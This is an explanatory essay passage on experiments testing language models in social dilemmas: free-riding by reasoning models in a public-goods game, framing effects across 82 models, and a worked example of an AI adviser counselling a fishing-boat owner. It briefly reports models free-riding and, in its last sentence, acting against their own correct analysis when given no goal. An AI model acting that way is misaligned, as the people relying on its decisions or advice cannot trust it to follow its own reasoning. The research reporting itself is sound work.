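An older experiment found that models built to reason at length often contributed less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) put seven copies of a model through 15 rounds of a linear public-goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members couldn't. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. If all seven agents were in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

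Llama 3.3 contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, and three other conventional models averaged between 13.7 and 14.9. None of the four ever free-rode, defined as giving 5 tokens or fewer. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode 69% of the time, while o1-preview gave 9.2 and free-rode 51% of the time.

More reasoning didn't always mean smaller contributions. A third reasoning model, o3-mini, gave 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting and 12.6 at its highest. The game had no threshold, so giving nothing was the best choice for a self-interested player unless rewards or punishments made giving more profitable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't tell the models whose interests to serve, so a low contribution could reflect selfishness or a correct reading of the payoffs. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their behaviour is weak evidence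 about current ones.

Wording can matter more than the type of model. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a choice that every living person supposedly had to make. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if at least half of everyone chooses B. In one version, the researchers began by stating that A guarantees survival. In the other, they stated that those who choose B die if most people choose A, and that everyone survives if most people choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times and could not communicate with the others.

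The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the rate for DeepSeek's models rose only from 25% to 35%.

A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who cares only about surviving should always choose A, but the chance of saving others could make B worth the risk. Suppose that 8 billion people vote and that every level of support for B is equally likely. Choosing B then carries a 50% chance of dying and a 1 in 8 billion chance of saving about 4 billion other people. The expected loss and the expected gain are both half a life, so someone who values every life equally could choose either. A slightly different forecast would favor one choice over the other, and if everyone reads the same question, its wording is some evidence of how they will answer.

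That defence wouldn't apply to an adviser, because the way one client phrases a question is almost no evidence of what everybody else will do. An adviser whose recommendation changed with the phrasing would be unreliable. But Wang and Zhang asked for a single letter, not for advice to a client, and all three experiments tested models mainly as players. None measured what people do after an AI system advises them. The closest evidence concerns delegation rather than advice. In a 2022 experiment cited in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, people who let artificial agents play the collective-risk game for them succeeded more often.

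### A specimen of honest advice

Suppose the owner of a fishing boat asks an AI system whether to stay in port this season. The system has information about the costs and a forecast of what other owners will do, but no information about how much this owner cares about the other owners. It could honestly answer as follows.

> Fishing is the better choice if you care only about your own income, but staying in port is better if you care even slightly about the other owners' income. Staying in port would cost you about $20,000. The fishery will recover if at least 25 of its 40 boats stay in, and its recovery is worth about $100,000 to each owner. Your choice decides the outcome only if exactly 24 others stay in, which has about a 9% chance of happening. There is a 65% chance that too few will stay in and you will lose the $20,000 for nothing. Otherwise, enough will stay in without you. On average,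 staying in port would therefore bring you about $9,000, less than it costs, and bring the other 39 owners about $340,000 between them. That makes it worthwhile if you value a dollar for another owner at 3 cents or more, without counting the benefit to your crew or anyone else who depends on the fishery. The 9% assumes that about 22 others will stay in, give or take 4, and that nobody will copy you. This forecast is based on last season's records and owners' stated plans, so it could be wrong. Other owners may also be getting advice from this system, and if that persuades more of them to fish, your chance of making the difference will be lower. Before you decide, you could ask whether any owners would stay in only if you did, because two would be enough to make staying in port worthwhile for you financially. If you find that only about a dozen others are staying in, it would be better to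 fish and press for a binding agreement.

The 9% is the probability of exactly 24 under a bell curve centred on 22 with a standard error of 4. Since the cost is a fifth of the benefit, a self-interested owner needs more than a 20% chance of being decisive. The table shows how the recommendation changes with the facts.

| What the adviser learns | Chance of being decisive | Counting only the owner's income | Counting all 40 owners equally |
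|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 9% | Fish | Stay in port |
| The number needed could be anything from 22 to 28 | 8% | Fish | Stay in port |
| Two owners will stay in only if this one does | 28% | Stay in port | Stay in port |
| About 16 others will stay in, not 22 | 1.4% | Fish | Stay in port |
| About 12 others will stay in | 0.1% | Fish | Fish |
| Exactly 25 owners, including this one, have agreed to stay in, and each is 98% reliable | 62% | Stay in port | Stay in port |

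The last row assumes that every owner outside the agreement fishes. A self-interested owner will keep to the agreement only if each of the other 24 members is at least 94% reliable, so the adviser should ask how well those members have kept earlier promises and whether they have put down deposits.

Uncertainty about the number of boats needed hardly matters here, because the forecast of what the other owners will do is so uncertain. An owner with time for only one enquiry should therefore talk to the other owners instead of paying for a better survey of the fish. If the owner also wants the AI system to book the boat's trips, the instructions should state what the owner has decided and whose income the owner counted, since several of the models above acted against their own correct analysis when nobody had given them a goal.
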